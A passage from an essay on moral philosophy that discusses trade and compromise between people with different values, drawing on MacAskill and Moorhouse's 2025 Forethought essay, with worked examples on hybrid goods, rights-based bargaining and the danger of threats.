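People can also trade without resolving their disagreements. In their 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse think that compromise between people with different values is the most likely route to a future close to the best possible. Their example is a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He controls a tiny share of the world's wealth, but he could end up with most of those coins because he cares about them far more than their current owners do.

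Moral wishes can work the same way. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob cares most about litter, he can start recycling in return for her not dropping litter, and both will think the world has improved. On a larger scale, people with ordinary tastes might take the Milky Way, while a small group who want as much happiness as possible take the other galaxies that humanity can reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. People might also share what MacAskill and Moorhouse call *hybrid goods*. For instance, those who value only bliss and those who value only wisdom could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

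People gain less from trade when they want very specific things from the same resources. Two groups that want to fill the universe with worshippers of different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect little gain from trade between people who see no limit to how much of something is worth having and who value distant and future resources as highly as nearby ones.

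Trade suits the non-interference rule better than the parliament does, because nobody has to accept a deal. But what people can trade depends on what they start with. Suppose Ivo has a right to be left alone, and the ten can pay one another in something that is worth the same to each of them. The nine could each pay him 0.2 to accept *h* = 1. Ivo would receive 1.8 in total, and all ten would end with 1.8 instead of 1. If the nine instead start with a right to harm him, Ivo would have to pay each of them at least 1 to stop. He would be paying at least 9 to save 1, so the harm would go ahead without compensation.

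Trade also makes threats profitable. Alice doesn't care about animals but knows that Bob does, so she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he hands over what he owns. Whether or not he gives in, Bob is worse off than if she had never existed. Forethought warns that if some harms take far fewer resources to cause than equally large benefits, carrying out a few threats could cancel most of the good in the future. If a unit of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good, using 1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats cancels all the good done with the other 99 per cent.

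MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied threats in much depth, and they aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them. Such a system could stop Alice, who would have no reason to hurt animals if Bob couldn't pay her. The fanatic would still want the heretics punished, so a ban on threats alone wouldn't protect them.
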